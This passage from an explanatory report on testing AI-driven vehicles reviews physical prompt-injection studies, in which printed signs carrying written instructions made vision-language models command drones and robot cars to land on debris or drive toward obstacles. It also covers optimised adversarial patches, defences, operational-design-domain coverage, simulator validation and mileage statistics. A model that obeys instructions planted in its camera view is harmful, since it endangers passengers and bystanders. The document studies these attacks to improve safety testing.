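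In the first stage of the search, a language model proposes short phrases and learns from the target's responses which ones work. In the second, an optimiser looks for the combination of phrase and colours that produces the attacker's desired answer on the most training images. The wording mattered more than the colours. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, the full method succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% for well-chosen wording in plain colours and 6.3% for well-chosen colours with poor wording.

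Burbano and colleagues tried three tasks: choosing a safe rooftop for an emergency landing, finding a police car from the air with a system called CloudTrack, and choosing a driving action. They inserted the signs digitally into simulated images for the drone tasks and into real street photographs for the driving task. The table shows the percentage of images not used in the search for which two general-purpose models gave the attacker's answer.

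| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Aerial tracking | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

InternVL2.5 gave the driving answer the attacker wanted a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues report a driving figure of 81.8% on the images used in the search. They took the questions from DriveLM but put them to general-purpose models, so the figure does not measure a model fine-tuned for driving, although it is often described as a result "on DriveLM".

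The headline figure of 95.5% for aerial tracking also needs correcting. The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* both give it, but the highest rate in the results tables is 92.5%. The conference slides by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), also titled *CHAI*, give 92%. For drone landing, the university's article gives 68.1% instead of the paper's 72.8%.

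The landing task also had a closed-loop test in AirSim, a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on a roof strewn with debris, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs. This is stronger evidence than the still images, since the sign had to work throughout an approach as the drone's height and viewing angle changed.

Burbano and colleagues ran their physical test with a small robot car in the corridors of a university building. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model output a command to proceed. GPT-4o output that command in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively.

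These rates are shares of wrong commands, not of collisions, and come from photographs that the researchers took from the robot's position under different conditions. Burbano and colleagues give no number of trials, speeds or distances in their account of the experiment, so a reader cannot tell how early the model read the sign or whether a moving car would have had time to recover. For the runs without an attack, they removed both the sign and the object that carried it. A blank sign, or one with unrelated text, would have shown how much of the effect came from the instruction.

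GPT-4o's explanations are still informative. In one case, it described the robot ahead, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A safety check that only tests whether the model noticed the obstacle would have passed this decision.

### How distance and angle limit the text

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the distances missing from the CHAI experiment. The attacker knows less than in CHAI and cannot see the user's request or query the target, but does know public details such as the system's name. A small ground vehicle sent its camera images to a server, where a VLM chose commands such as "turn left" or "stop". The table shows success rates in per cent for text at different distances and, in a separate test, viewing angles.

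| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 0° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 82 | 36 | 93 | 69 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 77 | 21 | 97 | 78 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 89 | 28 | 98 | 70 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) | 81 | 50 | 5 | 67 | 53 | 3 |

Ling and colleagues' results at 60 degrees contradict their claim that the attack is highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Darkness mattered much less, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night. Camera shake on rough grass cut the success rate for GPT-4o from 93% to 30%.

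The distances in these tests are far too short for a road. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds. To affect the car for three seconds, the text would have to be legible from about 42 metres, which requires letters roughly ten times as large at the same camera resolution. A success rate measured at 1 metre therefore can't be applied to a moving car. These results don't rule out a roadside attack, however, because an attacker could rent a billboard and many cars have sharper cameras than a small robot.

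Newer models may read small or tilted text better, which could make them more vulnerable. In simulation, the attack had its lowest success rates, 16% to 35%, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Ling and colleagues attribute to the model reading text in images less well. But developers can also train newer models to distrust such text, so a tester has to repeat the measurements on each version.

### Printed patches on JetBot and LIMO

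Text is not the only attack that researchers have printed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, built an attack called CAD that needs neither the target's weights nor any queries to it. GPT-4o first writes a false account of a scene, working backwards from a wrong driving decision to a misperception that would explain it. An optimiser then alters the image while CLIP, the image-text matching model, serves as the surrogate. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

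*L* = 0.75 *L*(false account) + 0.05 *L*(safety) + 0.75 *L*(difference)

The first loss falls as CLIP matches the image more closely to the false description. The second falls as CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe reverses, and the third falls as the image's features move away from those of the original image.

On recorded scenes, CAD lowered GPT-4o's score on a set of driving questions from 47.6 to 33.9 and the driving model Dolphins' score from 44.9 to 34.7. In CARLA, where the attack altered the images every 50 frames, LMDrive's average driving score over three repetitions fell from 49.3 to 40.0.

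Wang, Zhang and colleagues then printed patches and fixed them to a model stop sign and an obstacle vehicle on a purpose-built track. Two small robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, each drove every one of three routes three times with the patches and three times without, making 36 runs in total. Dolphins chose a command, such as going straight, and a language model converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. A run counted as successful if the robot finished the route without a collision.

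| Robot | Successful runs without patches | Successful runs with patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Overall, the success rate fell from 72% without patches (95% Wilson interval 49% to 88%) to 11% with them (3% to 33%). The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although repeated runs on one route are not fully independent.

Like the simulated patch studies, the trial lacks a control with an ordinary picture. Any sticker can make a stop sign harder to recognise, so the optimised pattern may not have caused all the failures. The definition of success also ignores some violations, since a robot that drove past the stop sign and hit nothing would still count as successful. Even without patches, the robots failed in 5 of 18 runs, which would be unacceptable in any road vehicle.

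Burbano and colleagues had much less success with pixel patches. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image fooled a version of LLaVA in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% did so in 40%. They suggest that a model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to fool with a patch than with a written instruction. The comparison is uneven because they tested the patches and the text on different models.

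### Defences that let the car keep reading

The simplest defence is to mask all detected text in the image before the model receives it. Ling and colleagues found that this protected the models best but also removed signs that a vehicle needs. Masking only suspicious keywords kept more useful text but stopped fewer attacks, because a harmful instruction can consist of ordinary words. They found the same trade-off between telling the models to ignore all text in the surroundings and telling them to ignore only irrelevant and harmful text.

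Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences without testing them: filtering the input or output, training the model to resist such commands, and adapting methods that give mathematical guarantees against patches. They also explain why authentication is difficult on a street. A household robot could obey only its household, but a car has to respond to an unfamiliar road worker holding a temporary sign. They prefer checking whether an instruction is appropriate to the vehicle's situation and task. GPT-4o's explanation in the corridor shows that this is hard, since the model had the relevant facts and still followed the sign.

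A tester has to measure two errors, obeying a false sign and ignoring a genuine one, because a defence that deletes all text would prevent the first but cause the second. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) includes both errors in edited street scenes. In one, an unprotected model followed a direction on a billboard although its user had told it to drive ahead. In another, it drove past a genuine road-closure sign, whereas the defended system stopped. These are individual examples, so they do not provide error rates.

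### From small robots to production cars

The nearest equivalent test on full-size cars involved an older technology than VLMs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four recent production cars past altered stop and speed-limit signs to test the systems that display detected signs to the driver. For safety, they drove at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park, always on sunny afternoons.

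They tried three published attacks, each designed on two surrogate models, and repeated every combination three times. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the two successful attacks was a version of RP2, the sticker method covered by Schneier (2017) in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*. RP2's inventors had reported 100% success in making a classifier misread a stop sign.

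The cars' memory may be part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but to create a false sign it has to work only once. If an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, it hides a sign with probability *p*ⁿ and creates a false one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time hides a sign in 35% of approaches, while one that works 10% of the time creates a false sign in 65%. The same reasoning applies to visual prompt injection. If a car stores an instruction after reading it once, a brief glimpse of the sign is enough, but if the model reconsiders its decision in every frame, the text has to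 keep working until the manoeuvre is under way. Testers need to find out which of these a vehicle does.

Fooling one component may also leave the car's behaviour unchanged. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks on object detection with the whole driving system running in closed loop, and found that none caused a collision or traffic violation. Attacks redesigned to account for the whole system were considerably more effective, so the finding does not guarantee that a car is safe from such attacks.

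How far the robot results apply to a production car depends on the attacker's goal. In the corridor test, the VLM's command alone determined whether the robot moved towards the obstacle. In the same situation, a car could be stopped by a separate braking system that uses lidar and radar, which do not detect the text on signs, but the system might not brake in time. In simulated tests, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, braked hard only when very close to the car ahead, even without an attack.

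An attack meant to make a car run a stop sign may fail because the car's stored map contains the sign or because the car detects crossing traffic. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* cites the detection of crossing traffic as a reason older sign attacks had limited effect, and calls CHAI more alarming. That concern is reasonable for a vehicle in which the VLM makes the final decision, but none of the CHAI tests included a production car's other sensors or brakes.

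Those safeguards help least when the false instruction leads to a manoeuvre that looks safe, such as stopping, turning into an empty street or taking a detour. There is no obstacle to trigger the brakes, and a map cannot rule out a temporary closure. Waymo's VLM can prompt such detours, so a tester should check whether text alone can trigger them.

No one appears to have published a track test of visual prompt injection or printed patches on a full-size vehicle driven by a generative model. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives two reasons why even ordinary controlled tests of end-to-end models on real vehicles are rare. Traffic at a real junction never repeats exactly, and moving a research model into a car requires matching it to the car's sensors and controls and guaranteeing that it responds in time.

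In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), researchers tested a commercial Tesla running Full Self-Driving on the closed Mcity track, without access to its software. They used a dummy vehicle and a dummy child on low platforms that a car can drive over without damage. The system passed all ten sampled cases, but the paper does not describe any of them as an attack. A tester could repeat such cases at several speeds with no sign, a blank sign, a sign with unrelated text and an attack sign, and compare how often the car hits the dummy.

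Malicious use on public roads also appears to be undocumented, and press coverage such as The Drive's describes research rather than real attacks. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because the attacker described by Burbano and colleagues can show the text on a removable display and delete it afterwards. Investigators would then need the car's camera recordings to find out what the model had read.

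## Validation against the operational design domain

A developer who has fixed a model's known weaknesses still has to show that the vehicle works throughout its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is claimed to work. The developer lists these conditions, turns them into test scenarios and measures how much of the list the scenarios cover. This works reasonably well for ordinary driving, but attacks don't fit naturally into a list of operating conditions.

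### Writing down an ODD

A robotaxi's operational design domain might include city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, by day and night, and exclude snow. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) to give developers, regulators and cities a common vocabulary for describing such domains. The standard sorts conditions into three groups.

| Group | Examples of attributes |
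|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, curves, lanes, signs, surface, junctions, temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, data connection |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the vehicle itself, including its speed |

An operational design domain (ODD) can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, as in "at night, only on lit roads". Under the ISO standard, boundaries should be objective, so "rain of up to 5 millimetres per hour" is better than "light rain". BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) gives practical guidance on applying the standard. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle simulation, has added OpenODD, a format for exchanging ODDs between software tools. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) argues that earlier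 definitions of the ODD relied on ambiguous terms, and proposes a mathematical one.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. If it snows two days a year in a city, snow belongs to the target domain even if the ODD excludes it. When it snows, the vehicle has to detect that it has left its ODD and carry out a fallback manoeuvre. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, but it is less clear about which of the two should be larger, since the same clause describes the target domain as often containing the ODD and the ODD as generally containing the target domain.

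The important conditions for a tester are those that occur in the target domain but fall outside the operational design domain (ODD). The ISO standard therefore calls for tests inside the ODD, outside it and at its boundary, which also check that the system switches on and off when it should. However, the standard does not cover basic procedures for testing each attribute or requirements for monitoring those attributes on the road.

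ISO 34503 applies mainly to vehicles that drive without constant human supervision. A supervised system such as XPENG's VLA 2.0 falls outside that main scope, but its maker can still write an operational design domain for it.

### From conditions to test cases

An ODD lists conditions, but a test also needs events. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of description that lead from conditions to events. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by distance driven, which they considered too expensive for highly automated vehicles.

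A **functional scenario** describes a situation in words so that experts can discuss it. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck around a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway.

A **logical scenario** replaces the description in words with ranges of numbers. The lanes might be 3.5 to 3.75 metres wide, the curve's radius 600 to 900 metres and the gap to the truck 20 to 80 metres. The scenario can also specify how likely each value is and how the values depend on each other. For example, the truck has to be ahead of the car, and lane width may vary with the curve's radius.

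A **concrete scenario** has one value from each range, such as a 3.6-metre lane, a 700-metre radius and a 35-metre gap. Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track. It becomes a test case when the tester adds pass and fail criteria (*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, 2020).

For a generative planner, a sensible criterion is a limit that many different paths can satisfy, such as staying in the lane and at least 1.5 seconds behind the truck. Requiring a single "correct" path would fail other paths that are also good driving. Testing ten values from each of the three ranges gives 1,000 concrete scenarios. Running each scenario twenty times, to allow for variation between runs, gives 20,000 simulated drives for this one situation.

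Testers cannot try every value in a continuous range, so they commonly divide the range into classes, try values near its limits and combine values of different attributes. Menzel and colleagues point out that these methods produce tests systematically but do not determine how much coverage is enough.

### What a coverage figure counts

ISO requires testers to compare the test scenarios with the ODD, but the result depends on what they count. One measure in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) uses tags from the ODD, such as "rain" or "night", and scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in". Coverage is complete when every tag occurs in at least one scenario of every category. A cut-in in daytime rain and another on a dry night cover "rain" and "night" for that category, so a database can have complete coverage without a cut-in on a rainy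 night.

Scores that average several kinds of coverage can hide larger gaps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods of generating scenarios on six aspects, each from 0.10 to 1.00, and calculates

score = 100 × (sum of the six ratings) / 6

One of the six aspects is the presence of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A method with the lowest rating on this aspect and full marks on the other five would still score 100 × 5.1 / 6, or 85. Another aspect is how well a user can control the scenarios, which is a useful feature of a tool but not a road condition. A buyer should therefore ask for the separate ratings.

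### Eight attributes with five values each

If an ODD has eight attributes, including road type, weather, light and speed, and the tester divides each into five values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Simulating each one once, at one minute per drive, would take about 271 days on one computer.

Pairwise testing reduces this by requiring only that every value of each attribute appears with every value of every other attribute in at least one test. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 700 combinations to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, one for each pair of attributes, so at least 700 / 28 = 25 tests are needed.

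In practice, 25 tests are not enough. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the best known limits on the size of such test sets. With five values per attribute, 25 tests suffice for up to six attributes, but eight attributes need at least 29, and the smallest set known in 2010 had 33. The next table shows how the number of tests grows when they must cover larger combinations.

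| Attributes combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | between 29 and 33 |
| 3 | 7,000 | between 145 and 185 |
| 4 | 43,750 | between 675 and 1,245 |
| 5 | 175,000 | between 3,130 and 5,954 |
| 6 | 437,500 | between 15,630 and 27,717 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 390,625 |

Pairwise testing needs few tests because it leaves out most combinations of three or more values. Each test contains 56 combinations of three values, so 33 tests cover at most 1,848 of the 7,000 and leave out at least 73%. Suppose a model misses cyclists only when it is night, the road is wet and a car with bright headlights is approaching. The tests include each pair of these conditions, but probably not all three together. The model could therefore pass every test, and the developer could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage.

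Experience with ordinary software suggests how many factors tests should combine. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that all or nearly all failures in NIST's studies involved between one and six factors. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, single values caused about 40% of the failures and combinations of two values caused another 30%, so tests covering every pair of values could have missed the remaining 30%. NIST argues that covering all combinations of four to six values gives very strong assurance.

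That argument is weaker for a generative model. If an ordinary program has a fault at "altitude zero and volume below 2.2", it fails whenever both conditions hold, so one test is enough to reveal the fault. But "night, wet road, approaching headlights" describes millions of different images, and a model might fail on 2% of them. One test would miss the problem 98% of the time, and the tester would need about 150 different scenes with that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Measuring how much of the code a test has run doesn't solve this problem, because such measures may not apply to neural networks, as NIST (2021) notes in a draft on combinatorial coverage.

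### Why coverage does not give a failure rate

A pairwise test set gives rare and common conditions roughly equal weight. This helps testers find faults, but the share of failed tests is a poor guide to how often the vehicle will fail in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if the numbers are reversed. With the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be about 90.7%.

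The same correction works for driving. If condition *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of the driving and the model fails in a share *p*ᵢ of scenarios under that condition, then

overall failure rate = Σ *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Suppose 90% of scenarios are dry, 9% rainy and 1% snowy, and the model fails in 0.1% of the dry ones, 1% of the rainy ones and 10% of the snowy ones. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.28%. A tester who ran equal numbers of each and didn't weight the results by how common each condition is would report 3.7%, thirteen times as much. But a tester who drew 1,000 scenarios at random would see only about ten with snow, too few to estimate the failure rate there. Testing snow heavily and weighting the results afterwards is better.

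Conditions also depend on each other, so knowing each one's share separately is not enough. Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the description of an ODD. The modeller states how often each condition occurs and how one affects another, for example how season affects temperature, and an algorithm completes the model. A tester can then draw realistic combinations and calculate how many tests a given quality target requires. Wiesbrock, who works for a software testing company, demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. The results can only be as accurate as the initial frequencies, which someone has to measure on the actual route.

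### A hostile sign inside a fully covered ODD

There is no natural frequency to enter for an attack. The attacker decides when it happens, and may repeat it once it works.

A model might pass a test by braking for a pedestrian on a dry city street by day, at 30 km/h. If someone then puts up a sign with a written instruction, like those Burbano and colleagues used to make a robot car's model proceed towards an obstacle, the model might accelerate instead. The scene is still inside the ODD and the coverage figure does not change, because the road, weather, light, speed and traffic are the same. A balloon that triggers a backdoor would also leave the scene inside the ODD, since balloons are an ordinary part of a city street.

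No heading in ISO's taxonomy concerns attackers. ISO does let testers choose undesired behaviours for a scenario, so they can describe a hostile driver who cuts in and brakes. The text on a sign is harder to capture. If "text on signs" became an attribute, six-word texts drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would give it 10¹⁸ possible values, too many for any covering set. Grouping the texts into classes such as "advertising" and "directions" would put harmless texts and effective attacks in the same class.

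It is better to keep the ODD and the threat model separate and combine them in the tests. The tester uses an optimised search to find the strongest attack text, then tries it in conditions taken from the ODD, because the success of a printed attack depends on distance, angle and light. Testing four versions of the sign (the attack and three harmless controls) in each of the 33 pairwise combinations would give 132 cases before repeats. The tests might show that the attack works only by day at less than 20 metres, which is more useful to know than a single average ASR. The developer should report this result separately from ODD coverage, because a stronger search might find a text that also works at night.

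### A training domain wider than the ODD

The second difficulty comes from what the model has learned. For an older component, such as a pedestrian detector, a developer can compare the labels in the training data with the ODD. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* describes software that does this for trains. It builds the ODD in layers, such as one for people and one for buildings, translates the training labels into the same terms, and displays the overlaps and gaps. If the ODD includes people in wheelchairs but no label does, the developer knows what data to collect.

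A VLM's backbone learns from text and images on almost every subject before it is trained on driving. The developer can compare the driving data with the ODD, but usually has no complete list of what the earlier data contained. Some of the knowledge gained from that earlier data is valuable because it may help the model understand scenes missing from driving datasets, such as a burning vehicle. But the model may also have learned to follow written instructions, a behaviour the ODD does not cover.

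An ODD restricts where and when a vehicle drives without restricting what its model has learned. An operator can easily use a weather forecast to keep a robotaxi out of snow, but almost any image or sentence can appear on a billboard inside the ODD. Conditions inside the ODD can also be rare in the training data. A rain gauge can show that a vehicle has left its ODD, but no comparable instrument measures how far a scene is from the training data. The model's confidence is a poor substitute when it hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as with Alpamayo's answers about clean images.

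### Generated test scenes for trains

Some conditions in an ODD are rare, expensive or dangerous to record, so developers also use generative models to make test scenes. *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models* (Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher, 2023) describes an attempt to do this for a train's camera system.

The researchers tested an ordinary neural network that labels every pixel of an image as rail, person, car or one of 16 other classes. They used RailSem19, a public dataset of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams, and kept 1,360 for testing. Their generator, a conditional generative adversarial network, receives a map of where each object is and a list of numbers that describes the style of each object. They sorted the styles in the dataset into ten groups and identified which ones looked sunny, cloudy, night-time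 or snowy. By replacing the style of the sky, they could turn a day scene into night while keeping the rails and people in the same places. For snow, they had to replace the style of every kind of object.

This design is well suited to testing because the correct label of every pixel is already known. Decker and colleagues scored the network by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 80 pixels as car, 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60 / 120 = 0.5. The table gives the scores for some of the classes.

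| Class | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail track | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Person | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Vehicle on the rails | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Truck | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Sky | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the network detects rails in any weather but misses most vehicles on them at night, which could cause a collision. Decker and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the generated images had faults. Scenes of mostly sky, plants and rails looked good, but buildings, people and cars often came out distorted. The generator was therefore least reliable for some of the most important objects. In one sequence that gradually changed from day to night, the network stopped detecting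 a vehicle on the rails, but by then the vehicle also looked unnatural.

The cloudy and sunny columns help separate the two causes. Neither condition should be hard for a camera, yet the score for people fell from 0.62 to about 0.5 and the score for trucks fell by more than half. Redrawing the image probably caused much of that loss. If so, the night score for people should be compared with a baseline closer to 0.5 than 0.62. The drop at night for vehicles on the rails is too large to explain this way, unless the generator draws them much worse in the dark.

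Two controls would help show how much the generator itself affects the score. The first is to redraw each image in its original style, so that any drop in the score must come from the generator. The second is to compare generated night scenes with real ones. Decker and colleagues report neither, and recommend that people inspect the generated images case by case. This is realistic for a few hundred suspicious failures, but inspecting only failures would miss scenes that the network passed because the generator had made them too easy.

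When the image style changed slightly, the network suddenly confused rail tracks with tram tracks, although the tracks looked almost unchanged to a person. Such jumps are a good reason to collect real images close to the style where the confusion began. The method could not yet add an obstacle to an empty track, so it tested changes in weather and light but not new events.

### World models as test tools

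World models produce moving scenes and can react to the vehicle. Waymo has developed one, as have Wayve (GAIA) and NVIDIA (Cosmos). Their value to a tester depends on what "realistic" means.

Developers often measure image quality by comparing statistics of generated and real images. A good score shows that the two sets look alike on average, but not that a pedestrian stands where the tester placed them, stays the same size from frame to frame or gets closer at the right speed when the car accelerates. In a closed-loop test, these details can determine whether the car stops in time. If a pedestrian who should be 20 metres away is drawn 10% too far away, the error is 2 metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about 0.14 seconds.

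A tester can first check the scene without the driving model, using a separate program to measure the positions of the road users in the generated images and compare them with the positions requested. Then the tester takes a recorded drive, has the world model redraw it with nothing changed, and gives both versions to the driving model. If the two planned paths differ by more than the driving model's usual variation between runs, the images, even if they look good to a person, are not faithful enough for this driving model.

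### Checking a simulator against real runs

The strongest check of a simulator is to run the same concrete scenarios in it and on a test track, with the same version of the driving software. Each scenario needs several runs in both settings, and the comparison should cover the speed, the path and the smallest distance to other road users. UN rules for approving automated vehicles also require manufacturers to show that their test tools are credible.

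Overall agreement is a misleading summary when failures are rare. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios in both settings, with these results.

| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in the simulator | 2 | 3 |
| Passed in the simulator | 5 | 90 |

The simulator and the track agree in 92 of the 100 scenarios, but a simulator that passed every scenario would agree in 93. The actual simulator found only two of the seven scenarios that failed on the track. A scenario that passed in it still had a 5% chance of failing on the track, compared with 7% for all scenarios, so a pass provides little reassurance. A developer therefore needs to publish the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced, and needs enough real failures to estimate it.

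Good agreement between simulated and real runs also supports the simulator only in conditions like those compared. Fifty matching runs on a dry track by day do not make it credible for snow at night. Yet developers most want generated scenes for conditions in which they have few real runs. They can partly make up for the missing runs by checking parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing generated images of fog with those a real camera records in artificial fog, but some uncertainty will remain.

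Attacks need a separate check because a world model may not reproduce them accurately. It may draw a street convincingly but turn the small print on a sign into meaningless shapes, so a driving model would appear to resist a written instruction that it could not read. World models also commonly compress and reconstruct images, and this could smooth away the fine pattern of an adversarial patch. Before testing an attack in a generated world, the tester should confirm that the sign is legible and that an attack known to work on a real camera image also works on the generated version.

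### When the test shares the model's blind spots

Real-world runs reveal differences between the simulator and the road only in the scenes that someone thought to test. If the driving model and the world model learned from similar data, they may have the same gaps. For example, if their data contained hardly any people in wheelchairs, the driving model may fail to recognise them, and the world model may rarely generate them or may draw them as people on foot. The driving model could then pass the simulated tests because they rarely, if ever, show it a person in a wheelchair.

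Tests in a simulator can miss a driving model's weaknesses if the simulator fails on the same types of scene. Suppose the driving model handles 5% of the scene types in its ODD badly, and the simulator cannot properly produce 5% of the scene types in that ODD. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, they overlap on about 0.25% of scene types, but if they coincide completely, tests in the simulator will miss every weakness the driving model has. Nobody knows the overlap for a given pair of models in advance, but similar training data increases it. The train study is a small example of shared training data, because the generator and the network under test both learned from RailSem19.

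Foretellix's *The Road to Safety* argues that AI cannot reliably check its own work. Foretellix has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that creates and checks scenarios by fixed rules, but the design it describes is sensible. A rule-based program first determines where every vehicle goes and checks that the movements are physically possible. A generative model then produces what the sensors would record, and further checks discard scenes that do not match what the tester intended.

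This prevents a generative model from changing the events of a test unnoticed. It only partly solves the problem of appearance, because the generative model still determines what a wheelchair looks like. The rules also cover only the situations their writers imagined. The risk is greater when, as at Waymo, the simulator and the automated critic share a foundation model with the driving software. An error in the critic could let bad driving pass even if the scene is rendered perfectly.

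Developers can look for shared blind spots by using material from outside their own training data, such as scenes recorded by another company, a simulator that calculates light and distance from physical laws, or descriptions of past accidents. Failures discovered only after release are especially useful because earlier tests missed them. The developer can recreate the scene of such a failure in the simulator being tested and run the software version that failed. If that software drives through the scene without trouble, the simulator has failed to reproduce a known danger.

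## Road mileage and failures found after release

Driving on public roads tests the complete vehicle in situations nobody had to anticipate, so it can reveal failures that a simulator and a driving model share. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles without one before that record is strong evidence of safety, and by then the developer has usually changed the software.

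### How many miles a clean record needs

If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

*P*(no failures) = exp(−*λn*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

exp(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At any higher rate, it would probably have had at least one by then. If the fleet does have one fatal crash, it needs about 470 million miles to support the same claim.

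Engineers had long used this kind of calculation for machine parts. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They took the human rates for 2013 as benchmarks and asked how many miles a fleet would need to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
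|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, and no failures occurred | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Detecting a reduction of only 5% in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

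Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Today's fleets are large enough for researchers to measure injuries, but at 5 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

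### What a software update does to the bound

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which requires the same software and conditions throughout, so three hundred million miles in sunny cities do not bound the failure rate in snow. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply about RAND's figures, pointed out that the cars must also encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with.

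Software updates are a bigger problem because they are frequent. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks, each version covers 30 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate in RAND's study.

A developer can count miles driven by an earlier version of a model only by showing that the new version is no worse. Engineers may be able to confine a change in a conventional component to one function and test that function. Retraining a generative model may change any of its behaviour, so the developer has to repeat the simulations and track tests that the mileage was meant to replace.

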